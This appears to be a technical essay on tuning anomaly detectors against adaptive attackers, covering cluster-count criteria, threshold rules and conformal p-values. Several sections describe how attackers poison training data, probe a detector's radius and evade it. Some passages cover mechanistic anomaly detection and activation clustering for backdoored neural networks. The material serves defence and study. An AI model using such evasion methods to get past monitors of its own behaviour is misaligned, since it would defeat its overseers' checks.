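# Tuning anomaly detectors on validation data when an adversary can adapt

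## What is tuned in an anomaly detector and what an attacker can do to it

An anomaly detector is a program that gives each input an anomaly score, which measures how far the input is from what the program has learned as normal. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Nobody has to collect examples of every attack beforehand, which is useful because attacks are rare, varied and often new, while normal behaviour is usually easy to record. But somebody must choose the threshold and the detector's other settings, usually by trying candidates on data set aside for that purpose and keeping whichever does best. This works well as long as nobody benefits from the detector being wrong, but an attacker does.

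Security teams run anomaly detectors over network traffic and system logs, and plant operators can use them to monitor the sensors at a waterworks. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) authenticates users by applying one to their log records. A newer use, mechanistic anomaly detection, searches a neural network for unusual internal activity behind outputs that may look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off.

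### Centres, distances and a radius

Take a server that receives web requests. The defender turns each request into a list of numbers, its features (its length, say, or how often each short run of characters occurs in it), so that a request becomes a point x in space. A clustering algorithm, usually k-means, then places k centres c₁, …, cₖ among the normal points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres settle. A new request gets the score

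s(x) = minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖,

which is the straight-line distance to the nearest centre, and the detector raises an alarm when s(x) > r. Normal, on this account, is whatever lies inside one of k balls of radius r.

With k = 1 there is a single ball around the mean of all the normal data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies this centroid detector under attack. One centre is often too few. Suppose the server handles short page requests by day and long backups by night. The mean falls between the two groups, where no normal request lies, and the ball has to be large enough to reach both. An attack that lands in the empty middle scores as more normal than anything the server actually does. Two centres and a smaller radius fix this. With far too many centres, the detector memorises its data, and a harmless request that is slightly new scores as anomalous.

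People still build on this scheme. *MirGuard* (2025), an intrusion detector for audit logs, uses a neural network to turn records of which process touched which file into points. It then applies the detector just described, using k-means and raising an alarm when a point's distance to the nearest centre exceeds a preset threshold. Its only addition is to divide each distance by the average such distance in the training data, which puts scores from different datasets on a comparable scale. One of the scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses a single centre. It is the distance between a language model's internal activations and the mean of its activations on trusted examples, adjusted for how widely the trusted data spread in each direction, so the ball becomes an ellipsoid.

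The running example has a known weakness. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) points out that k-means assumes convex clusters of similar size, whereas the categories in intrusion data differ greatly in size. Some clustering methods find the number of clusters automatically, but they still require a minimum cluster size, a minimum density or a choice of distance function, so switching algorithms changes which settings need tuning without removing the need to tune.

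### What the defender fits and what the defender tunes

An algorithm fits the centres to data, and the defender tunes the rest: the features, the cluster count k, the radius r and, for time series, the length of the window that the detector scores at once. The defender has to choose the features, k and window length before fitting, but can choose r after seeing scores.

Defenders normally split the data three ways. They fit the detector on training data, tune it on validation data that were not used for fitting, and use test data only after every setting is final, to measure the error rates they report. Results on the training data are too optimistic because k-means places the centres near the training points, which makes the distances too small. With one centre per point, they would all be zero. Results on the validation data are also too optimistic, though less so, because a defender who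 tries two hundred configurations and keeps the best has partly selected for luck.

Kloft and Laskov's experiment is a small example of the whole procedure. They drew 1,000 harmless web requests for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, then added ten attacks to each of the validation and test sets. They compared features built from runs of one, two or three bytes, as well as several distance measures, and repeated everything over 1,000 random splits. Runs of three bytes did best. In their later attack experiments, they set the radius so that one normal request in a thousand would raise an alarm.

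Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, which compares eleven detectors on recordings from a water-treatment testbed. For most of the detectors, they split the data 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, fitted on only the normal part of the training data, chose each threshold on labelled validation data, and froze it before using the test set. The amount of tuning varied widely. They tried 216 configurations of a neural detector that reads sequences and settled on a window of 30 time steps. They kept a cluster-based detector at eight clusters, at or near the software's default, because changing its settings had helped too little in early trials. Window length also affects what counts as an error, because a window is labelled an attack if any of its steps is.

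Ozbek and colleagues explicitly assume that their validation data are clean, meaning that the attacker has neither added to the data nor altered them. Real plants may not meet this assumption. Clean data can still include attacks, and the defender needs some labelled ones to estimate how many the detector would miss.

### Counting errors

The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that don't. Changing the radius lowers one rate but raises the other. The invented numbers below are for a validation set of 1,000 normal requests and 50 attacks.

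| Radius r | Normal requests beyond r | False-positive rate | Attacks within r | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 8% | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% | 4 | 8% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5% | 12 | 24% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1% | 25 | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught (100% minus the miss rate) against the false-positive rate for every possible r. Each row of the table is one point on the curve. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly picked attack scores higher than a randomly picked normal input. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues report an average area of 0.94 for one of their scores on one language model and 0.79 for the same score on another. No detector they tried worked across all models and tasks.

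The area under the ROC curve can hide what matters in practice because it includes performance at false-positive rates that no operator would tolerate. Kloft and Laskov therefore counted only the part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that limit is lenient for busy systems. *MirGuard* reports a false-positive rate of only 0.03% and a miss rate of about 1% on one dataset, but the dataset holds 3.5 million harmless items, so scoring them all at that rate would produce roughly a thousand false alarms. The water-treatment detectors had miss rates of about 14% to 42% on the test set, even with clean training data, thresholds tuned on clean validation data, and no attacker trying to evade them.

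### Poisoning, probing and evasion

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker controls. Control of training data allows poisoning, access to the system's responses allows probing, and control of the inputs to a finished system allows evasion. An attacker may combine these attacks.

Poisoning happens earliest, while the defender is still fitting and tuning the detector. Kloft and Laskov's attacker cannot change stored data and can only send new requests, but that is enough if the detector keeps retraining on its traffic. By sending requests that fall just inside the radius on the side of the planned attack, the attacker can shift the centre until the attack also falls inside. If the validation data come from the same stream, the attacker can influence the tuned settings too. Suppose a defender tolerates a false-positive rate of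 0.1% and therefore picks r = 5 from the table. Two planted requests at distance 8, which the defender takes for normal, are enough to raise r to 8 under the same rule. A tight group of planted requests, far from the rest, might also make an extra cluster seem worthwhile, which would give the attack its own centre.

Probing reveals what the tuning produced, above all the radius, without changing any of the settings. An attacker who has one request that passes and another that sets off the alarm can test the point halfway between them and keep halving the gap. Ten such tries locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the original distance. If the detector also returns its score, the attacker can repeatedly adjust a request in whichever direction lowers the score. According to NIST, recent evasion attacks that rely on queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is for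 classifiers that return an answer to anyone who queries them, and an attacker can learn much less from a detector whose alarms appear only on an operator's screen.

Evasion also leaves k and r unchanged, but it makes the miss rate the defender used to choose r unreliable, because the attacks that arrive no longer resemble those in the validation data. The attacker reshapes the attack until it lies near any one of the k centres, while making sure it still works. In the *MirGuard* experiments this meant adding links in the audit record between malicious and harmless items. At the heaviest setting, the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, fell from 0.97 to 0.53 for a rival detector and from 0.99 to 0.89 for *MirGuard*, though the paper says manipulation on that scale would be hard to carry out unnoticed. Attackers can also craft inputs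 whose activations inside a neural network mimic normal ones, and Keenan and colleagues designed their method with this in mind.

Real attackers can use simple methods to evade detection. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything.

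Kloft and Laskov also mention a simple nuisance attack, in which attackers send junk to set off false alarms until the operator switches the system off. If the operator raises r instead, the attacker has influenced how the detector is tuned.

### How much the attacker knows

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a way to protect a system such as an anomaly detector. Their reason is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning and asks defenders to assume an adversary with complete knowledge of the defence's inner workings. Some secrets remain legitimate, such as the key that cryptographers hide when they publish an algorithm. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online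 Content* (2025) adds a practical reason not to rely on a secret detector, since the structure or code of many detectors is already public and attackers can infer the rest or break in and take it.

The centres and the radius would not really work as the key, because a key is random and the centres summarise normal data, which other people can often collect. Kloft and Laskov make this point about network traffic, where an attacker who listens in on the same application sees approximately the same harmless requests that the detector trained on. For the centroid detector, if defender and attacker each average 1,000 independent requests from the same source, their centres will typically differ by √(2/1000), or about 4.5%, of the typical distance between a request and the centre. The radius is harder to copy, because a threshold that only one normal request in a thousand exceeds depends on the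 few strangest requests in the sample. An attacker can allow for this by aiming well inside the estimated radius.

This argument assumes that the attacker can listen in, which is easier on a shared network than in a closed plant, and knows or can guess the features. NIST calls attacks made with such partial knowledge "gray-box" attacks. It describes a common next step, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds the attack against it, and then uses that attack on the real target. How well the attack transfers depends on the two models. Still, a defender who tunes as if r were secret is relying on the attacker not trying to learn it.

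### Why a good validation result can mislead

Validation estimates how often the detector will err on inputs like those already seen. This is useful for normal inputs because ordinary users do not deliberately try to trigger the detector, although their behaviour does drift, which is why defenders refit. The estimate may not hold for attacks, because an adaptive attacker chooses the input after the defender has chosen the settings.

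V(a) is the set of all versions of an attack a, including a itself, that still do what the attacker wants. Validation measures the share of attacks with s(a) ≤ r. Against an attacker who knows the detector, the relevant measure is the share of attacks for which at least one version a′ in V(a) has s(a′) ≤ r. This second share is always at least as large as the first, but the defender can't tell from the validation data how much larger it is, because the data contain only one version of each attack.

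The invented table illustrates the size of the gap. Suppose every attacker can rework an attack so that it scores one unit lower. At r = 3, the detector then misses every attack that originally scored 4 or less, so the miss rate is 24% instead of the 8% measured on validation data, while the false-positive rate stays at 2%. To get the miss rate back to 8%, the defender would have to shrink the radius to 2, which would quadruple the number of false alarms. If attackers can lower their scores by two units, the miss rate at r = 3 is 50%.

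Adding reworked attacks to the validation data only partly fixes the problem, because those attacks were designed against a detector with specific centres and a specific radius. When the defender retunes the detector, the attacker's best response changes too, and the reworked attacks in the validation set become outdated.

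## Choosing the number of clusters and other settings by cross-validation

Tuning a detector means searching through candidate settings for the ones that work best, and the usual way to compare candidates is cross-validation. The search has six steps:

1. List the candidates. Ten values of k and three window lengths make 30 combinations.
2. Split the data into parts, called folds.
3. For each candidate, fit the detector on all folds but one, score it on the fold left out, and repeat until every fold has had its turn.
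4. Average the scores.
5. Choose the candidate with the best average.
6. Refit the detector with those settings on all the folds together, since each fit during the search used only some of them.

Cross-validating 30 candidates with five folds takes 150 fits, plus the final refit. The defender then sets the threshold, preferably on normal data not used in the refit.

Random folds are a mistake for time-ordered data. The water level in a tank hardly changes from one second to the next, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the held-out fold, and a detector that has only memorised its data scores well. A random split also lets the detector train on Thursday's traffic and then judge Wednesday's, which it can never do in use. The remedy is to split by time, fitting the detector on the first ten days and scoring it on the eleventh, then fitting it on the first eleven and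 scoring it on the twelfth, and so on.

Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *CyPhERS*, automated this search for a laboratory water-distribution system. Each of their detectors forecasts one quantity, such as the level in a tank or the number of packets reaching a controller, and its anomaly score is the average forecasting error over the last ten seconds. They tried 36 settings of a simple forecasting model for each tank level and 108 settings of a neural network for each network quantity that varied in normal operation. They compared the settings by time-ordered cross-validation on normal data, retrained the model with the best settings on all of that data, and set the threshold using a separate normal recording. They rescaled each fold using the smallest and largest values in its training part only, because using the whole fold would leak information about the held-out part. The search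 used no attack data, so it selected the settings that forecast best, which may not be the best for detecting attacks.

### Criteria for k

Suppose normal data lie on a line, half of them around 0 and half around 10, each half with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone looking at a plot would choose k = 2, but an automatic search needs a numerical criterion. The average squared distance from a training point to its nearest centre is unsuitable because it keeps falling as k rises, from 26 with one centre to 1 with two and 0.68 with three.

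Measuring the distance on held-out data hardly helps. A third centre splits one of the two groups in half, and new points from that group also lie closer to their nearest centre than before. Cross-validation guards against memorising the training data, but this improvement doesn't come from memorising, and the plain distance includes no penalty for extra centres.

Held-out likelihood adds the missing penalty for unneeded clusters. The defender replaces each ball with a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with its own centre, spread and weight, giving a Gaussian mixture with k components. The mixture assigns every point x a probability density p(x), and the defender scores the mixture by the average of ln p(x) over the held-out fold. The total probability is always 1, so a component placed where it isn't needed takes density away from somewhere else.

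The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) needs no held-out data. With n training points, a mixture with q adjustable numbers and a maximised likelihood L on the training data,

BIC = −2 ln L + q ln n,

and the lowest value wins. A mixture on a line has q = 3k − 1 (k centres, k spreads and k − 1 free weights), so each extra component has to raise ln L by at least 1.5 ln n to pay for itself.

The silhouette score uses only distances. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the clustering's score is the average of these scores over all points. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a value near 0 means that the boundary between clusters runs through a dense group of points.

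These are the approximate values for 1,000 normal points:

| k | Average squared distance | Held-out ln p(x), average | BIC | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | −3.05 | 6,110 | undefined |
| 2 | 1.0 | −2.11 | 4,259 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −2.11 or slightly lower | about 4,275 | 0.71 |

Cluster stability measures whether the same clusters come back when the data change a little. The defender fits the detector separately to two random halves of the data and counts the pairs of points that both fits put in the same cluster or both put in different clusters. With k = 2, the fits agree on practically every pair. With k = 3, one fit may split the group at 0 and the other the group at 10, so that they agree on only about three quarters of the pairs.

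All four criteria select k = 2 here because the example is easy, but they can disagree on real data. The silhouette score cannot select k = 1 because b is undefined when there is only one cluster. BIC and held-out likelihood both assume bell-shaped clusters, so they may select several components for a single long or curved cluster. None of these criteria measures how many attacks the detector catches.

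### Tuning with labelled attacks

A defender with examples of attacks can measure detection directly, by computing the miss rate or the area under the ROC curve for each candidate and keeping the best. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) fits some detectors on normal data alone but chooses their settings with labels, and concedes that they are "not truly unsupervised". Settings chosen this way depend on which attacks the defender has examples of.

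Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, measured how much this can matter. Their detector looks for images altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. It combines three anomaly scores computed from the network's hidden layers, with weights learned from labelled attacks. In one experiment they tuned and tested on the same kind of attack. In another they tuned everything on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the whole image in a single step, and tested on three others: BIM, which repeats that step many times, and DeepFool and CW, which search for very small changes that still cause misclassification.

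The area under the ROC curve fell in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and unfamiliar attack. The median loss was about 0.045, which many defenders could accept. But on one network and dataset, the area for BIM fell from 0.995 to 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though BIM is the attack most closely related to FGSM. The area for one of the three component scores had dropped to 0.31 there, so it usually rated attacks as more normal than ordinary images, while the area for another was still 0.98. The weights learned from FGSM presumably relied on the wrong component.

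Craighero and colleagues call the method robust to unknown attacks because either the combination or one of its components still did best in almost every setting. But that only ranks it against other detectors, which would do little to reassure a defender who had tuned on FGSM, seen an area of 0.999 on that attack and then met BIM. The attackers also didn't know about the detector, and the paper leaves attacks designed to fool it for later work.

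### Tuning without labelled attacks

A defender with only normal data can measure false positives but not misses, so needs a substitute for detection performance. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), on sounds inside electric vehicles, lists some common ones. One is reconstruction error, where the defender picks the model that best reproduces held-out normal data. Another is model centrality, where the defender picks the model whose outputs agree most with those of the other candidates. This only helps if most candidates are reasonable.

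Defenders can also borrow settings tuned on labelled data from elsewhere. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) selected its settings on 20 public time series reserved for tuning, then applied them unchanged to recordings from vehicles. It also checked, without labels, that the vehicle data weren't an outlier among the public series. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) similarly tuned on batteries with labelled faults and used the same settings on unlabelled ones. Zhao and Akoglu's *HPOD* (2024) searches for settings for a new dataset, using the past performance of many settings on benchmark datasets to predict which will do well. Borrowing works to the extent that the new anomalies resemble the old ones, and an attacker can deliberately make them different. Some defenders don't search at all. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection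 for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) took its settings from standard practice.

Dai and Fan (2025), in *AutoUAD*, propose criteria that need neither labels nor earlier datasets. Their Expected Anomaly Gap starts from the observation that even normal data contain some odd points, and assumes that a good detector gives those few points clearly higher scores than the rest. Cut the list of training scores at some value ξ. Let w₀ be the share of scores below the cut, μ₀ their mean and σ₀² their variance, and let w₁, μ₁ and σ₁² be the same quantities above it. The gap at ξ is

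w₀w₁(μ₀ − μ₁)² / (w₀σ₀² + w₁σ₁²),

which is large when the two groups lie far apart and each is tight. Nobody knows the right place to cut, so the criterion averages the gap over cuts in the top 20% of scores, on the assumption that at most a fifth of the training data resemble anomalies. The defender picks the settings with the largest average.

Dai and Fan themselves warn that this criterion can overfit, because it uses only the training scores and a flexible detector can produce a large gap there without detecting anything new. They prefer a measure that compares the scores of held-out training data with those of random noise, and report that it beat existing selection rules across 38 datasets. However, random noise is a weak substitute for an attacker's inputs, which are designed to look normal.

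Li, Sano and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model*, later used the Expected Anomaly Gap to choose among dozens of settings for each of several detectors on conveyor-belt machines. They restricted the cuts to the top 10% of scores. They kept their 2,000 labelled faulty records out of this step to avoid tuning the detectors to known failures, which is a sensible precaution for security too. Their experiments compare input features rather than selection rules, so they don't show whether the criterion led to good settings.

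Some label-free criteria are biased towards more clusters. *ADAMM* (Sotiropoulos, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) looks for irregular accounting entries with a neural network that groups normal entries around K centres. It chooses K and the other settings by the smallest total distance between training points and centres. For a fixed set of points, this total falls as K rises, although the network also moves the points as it learns, which complicates the comparison. The chosen model beat the average of all the candidates, but that only shows the rule is better than picking at random, and *ADAMM* tests no other rule.

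In the particle physics paper *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025) hid known numbers of simulated signal events among ordinary collisions so they could check each rule for choosing a detector against the truth. In an example training run, the usual validation loss showed no visible relation to detection performance, because it averages over all events and nearly all of them are background. They did much better with a criterion that counts how many more events score above the threshold than expected from a background-only sample. A network defender could apply the same criterion to recent traffic and a reference sample, provided the reference sample contains no attacks.

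### The best of many candidates

Whichever criterion the defender uses, the selected candidate's validation score overstates its performance. Suppose 200 candidates all truly miss 20% of attacks, and the defender tests each on 50 labelled attacks. A candidate misses 10 on average, but if the candidates' errors were independent, the luckiest would miss about 3, and the defender would report a miss rate of 6% instead of 20%. Real candidates are tested on the same 50 attacks and often make the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the number of labelled attacks increases.

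Hein and colleagues saw this effect in data that contained no signal. When they used the true labels to choose the best stages of a network's training, the result was slightly better than random guessing because random fluctuations had made some stages look useful. *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, a page from the Lamarr Institute, likewise warns that biased selection of settings inflates results in published comparisons.

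Nested validation removes this bias by running the whole search inside another cross-validation. The defender sets aside an outer fold, runs all six steps on the remaining data, including the choice of settings, and then tests only the winner on the outer fold. The defender repeats this for every outer fold and averages the winners' scores. Different outer folds may produce different winners, which is fine because the average estimates how well the search procedure performs, rather than any particular setting. To get the detector to use, the defender runs the search once more on all the data. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 200 candidates, estimating performance takes 5,000 fits, compared with 1,000 for a plain search.

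An untouched test set serves the same purpose with less computing, but with only 50 labelled attacks, the defender may have none to spare. Nested validation can also test the selected settings on kinds of attack they were not tuned on, much as in the FGSM experiment, if each outer fold contains one entire family of attacks. This still doesn't measure how well the detector works against an attacker who reacts to it.

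### How backdoor detectors choose k

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding altered images to its training data, such as stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limits. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) search for such images by clustering. They train the network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image. They then reduce the activations to fewer dimensions and run k-means with k = 2, separately for each label. The idea is that the network gives real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs the same label for different reasons, and that the activations reflect the difference.

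Here k is fixed at two, with one cluster for genuine images and one for planted ones. But k-means returns two clusters even when no images have been planted, so the method needs another way to tell whether any have. One option Chen and colleagues offer is the silhouette score. A low score means the split is artificial and the label is probably clean, while a high score means there really are two groups and the smaller one is suspect. They suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, based on three datasets, but prefer to set it from trusted data where any exist. The method therefore still needs tuning, but of the silhouette threshold rather than k.

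A later defence, cluster impurity, uses BIC to choose the number of mixture components for each label, so that planted images can form their own cluster. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), who propose a rival method in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, report that BIC always picks a single component when the activations have too many dimensions, even for the label that the attacker targeted. The likely reason is that BIC penalises each extra parameter. If each component has its own full covariance matrix, an extra component adds 66 parameters in 10 dimensions and 131,841 in 512. With 5,000 images per label, it must raise the log-likelihood by about 0.06 per image in 10 dimensions and about 112 in 512 to offset the penalty. Compressing the activations first lowers the penalty but may discard the direction in which the planted images differ. Xiang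 and colleagues also report that two-cluster k-means often fails to separate the planted images after compression.

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, chose far more components. They fitted mixtures to the weights of 18 clean face-recognition networks and flagged other networks whose weights looked unlikely. They compared twelve component counts from 1 to 3,000 using the Akaike information criterion, which replaces BIC's ln n with 2 and so penalises extra components much less on large datasets. The best counts were 1,792 and 512, depending on whether they read the layer's weight matrix by rows or by columns, and these are exactly the numbers of weight vectors in that layer. The counts probably match because all the networks started from the same pretrained weights, so each vector stayed nearly the same across networks and got its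 own component.

The chosen mixtures perfectly separated 12 clean networks from 22 backdoored ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and each component is fitted to about 18 weight vectors. With 1,000 components, one of the two readings worked equally well, so the exact number of components may matter less than its order of magnitude.

### What a wrong k gives the attacker

In the earlier example, the normal data lie around 0 and 10. If the defender allows 1% false positives, measured on clean data, then with k = 1 the centre is at 5 and the radius must be 7.3, so the detector accepts everything from about −2.3 to 12.3. An attack at 5, in the empty middle, gets a score of zero. With k = 2, the radius shrinks to 2.6 and the detector accepts only −2.6 to 2.6 and 7.4 to 12.6. It flags the attack at 5, which is now 5 units from the nearest centre.

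Now suppose that 2% of the training data are attack points scattered around 20, while the defender still sets the radius on clean data. With k = 2, the centres land at 0 and about 10.4, and an attack at 20 still scores 9.6, far outside the radius. With k = 3, the third centre lands on the attack points, because placing it there reduces the average squared distance from 2.9 to 1.0, whereas splitting the group at 0 would reduce it only to 2.6. An attack at 20 then scores zero, and the detector accepts everything from about 17.4 to 22.6.

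The criteria for k do not prevent this. If the defender computes them on the contaminated data, they are all better with three centres than with two. The average held-out log-likelihood rises from −2.51 to −2.20, BIC for 1,000 points falls from about 5,055 to 4,448, and the silhouette score rises from 0.86 to 0.89. The three clusters are also stable, since the planted group appears in both halves of the data. Five planted points in a thousand would be enough for BIC to favour the third centre. The data do contain three groups, but the criteria don't show which of them are normal.

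Both too few and too many clusters can therefore help an attacker. With too few, the attacker needs no access to the training data and only has to know that the detector accepts points between the groups. An extra centre does little harm if the training data are clean. With k = 3, the accepted range then grows from 10.3 units to about 11.0. The extra centre becomes dangerous when an attacker can add points to the training data, because it can settle on them.

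## Setting the alarm threshold from validation data

The defender chooses the threshold last, after fitting the detector and fixing its other settings. The usual method is the quantile rule. The defender picks a tolerable false-positive rate α, scores n clean normal inputs, and sets the threshold so that a fraction α of the scores lies above it. With 1,000 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, and ten normal inputs score higher.

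The false-positive rate is exactly 1% on those 1,000 inputs, but it usually differs on new inputs because the threshold depends on which 1,000 were sampled. Over many such samples, the rate on new inputs averages about 1.1%. It exceeds 1% for 58% of samples and about 1.7% for one sample in twenty.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated the problem by simulating 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 points, about half of them normal. They set a threshold on each dataset to keep false positives at or below 5%, but only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate within that limit. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, as expected, since nothing was being fitted and averaging the false-positive rate over five equal parts of a sample gives the rate for the whole sample.

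### The order-statistic correction

The remedy is a somewhat higher threshold, and Tong and colleagues calculate how much higher. The defender picks a second number, δ, which is the acceptable risk of ending up with a true false-positive rate above α. The threshold is then the m-th smallest score, where m is the smallest rank that satisfies

Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ.

(They write k for the rank, but k is already the cluster count here.)

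To derive the sum, let q be the unknown score that exactly a share α of all normal inputs exceed. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold, which is the m-th smallest of the n scores, lies below q. That happens only if at least m of the scores lie below q. Each score lies below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the sum is the probability of getting at least m heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α. This calculation doesn't depend on how the normal data is distributed or how the detector works, so the rule works with any anomaly score.

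For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the two rules compare as follows:

| Clean normal scores | Scores above the threshold, quantile rule | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1%, quantile rule | Scores above the threshold, corrected rule | Average true rate, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 65% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58% | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 53% | 83 | 0.84% |

More data barely help the quantile rule stay under its target, but they make the overshoots smaller. They mainly reduce how far the correction has to raise the threshold. With 1,000 scores, the correction moves the threshold from the 990th score to the 996th. The defender then gets, on average, half the false alarms they were prepared to accept, but misses any attack that scores between the two thresholds.

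The rule also has a minimum sample size. The highest threshold it can offer is the largest score, m = n, and the sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ⁿ, which is the chance that all n scores lie below q. If even that is more than δ, no score in the sample will do. The defender therefore needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At δ = 5%, this comes to 59 scores for α = 5%, 299 for α = 1% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%, or roughly 3/α. A defender with fewer scores has to accept a larger α or δ.

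The validation scores must be independent and come from the same distribution as the scores of future normal inputs. Tong and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method, and it is a serious one for industrial data. Because a tank's water level changes slowly, 3,000 consecutive readings may contain only a few dozen independent ones, and a defender who counts them all will greatly overestimate how safe the threshold is. The method is still used, for example in *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package that extends it to several classes ranked by importance.

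### Fresh scores for the threshold

The coin-toss argument also assumes that the detector was fixed before anyone looked at the n scores. This assumption is false for training data and, less obviously, for validation data that the defender used to choose the cluster count.

Suppose 20 candidate detectors are equally good. The defender computes a corrected threshold for each from the same 1,000 normal scores and keeps the candidate that catches the most labelled attacks. A low threshold catches more attacks, so this favours a candidate whose threshold came out too low by luck. For any one candidate, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% is about 3%. If the candidates' errors were independent and the defender always kept the unluckiest one, that chance would be 44%. Shared errors usually lower it, but the defender can't tell by how much.

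The simplest solution is to set the threshold on normal data that was not used in the selection. Another is to divide δ by the number of candidates, so that the bound holds for all of them at once. With 20 candidates, this raises the minimum sample for α = 1% from 299 to 597, which may be easier than collecting a second dataset. This correction still requires that none of the candidates was fitted on those scores.

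*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) chooses a detector on a validation set, discards that set to avoid leakage, and gets its reference scores by resampling the training data. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) describes several methods of this kind for defenders with little data. In the leave-one-out version, the defender scores each point with a detector fitted on all the others, so every point can be used for both fitting and calibration.

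### Conformal p-values

Many recent papers set thresholds through conformal p-values, which are closely related to the quantile rule. The p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + the number of the n clean normal scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. If x is normal, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. With 1,000 scores and α = 1%, an alarm requires that no more than nine of them reach s(x). The threshold is then the 991st smallest score, one place above the quantile rule's.

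That one place is enough to bring the average false-positive rate down to 1%. But this is an average over all the samples the defender might have drawn, and the true rate for the sample actually drawn still exceeds 1% about 46% of the time. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) make the same objection in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, where they point out that the guarantee describes many researchers with different datasets, though each researcher has only one. They show that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of false alarms the defender expects in the sample. Ten expected false alarms give a spread of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%. Even with 1,600 scores, a detector set to 1% has about a 3% chance of a true rate above 1.5%.

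Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values upwards so that, with probability 1 − δ, they are valid for the sample in hand. This guarantee holds for every α at once, whereas Tong and colleagues' rule covers only one α fixed in advance. The defender can therefore choose the threshold after seeing the results, but the test is less sensitive. With 1,000 scores and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, so a defender aiming for 0.1% false positives would never raise an alarm.

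Errors in the threshold also affect all later inputs together, because the detector compares them with the same n scores. This matters to a defender who pools weak evidence from many events. Bates and colleagues analyse Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into a single test. With three times as many events as reference scores, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

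### Base rates

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when traffic is heavy. On a network with a million normal events a day, it produces 10,000. If the network also receives 100 attacks a day and the detector catches 80 of them, only 80 of the 10,080 alarms are genuine, or one in 126. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 840 hours of analyst time a day.

Keeping false alarms to a manageable ten a day requires α = 0.001%. At that rate, the order-statistic rule needs about 300,000 independent clean scores, more than most defenders could vouch for.

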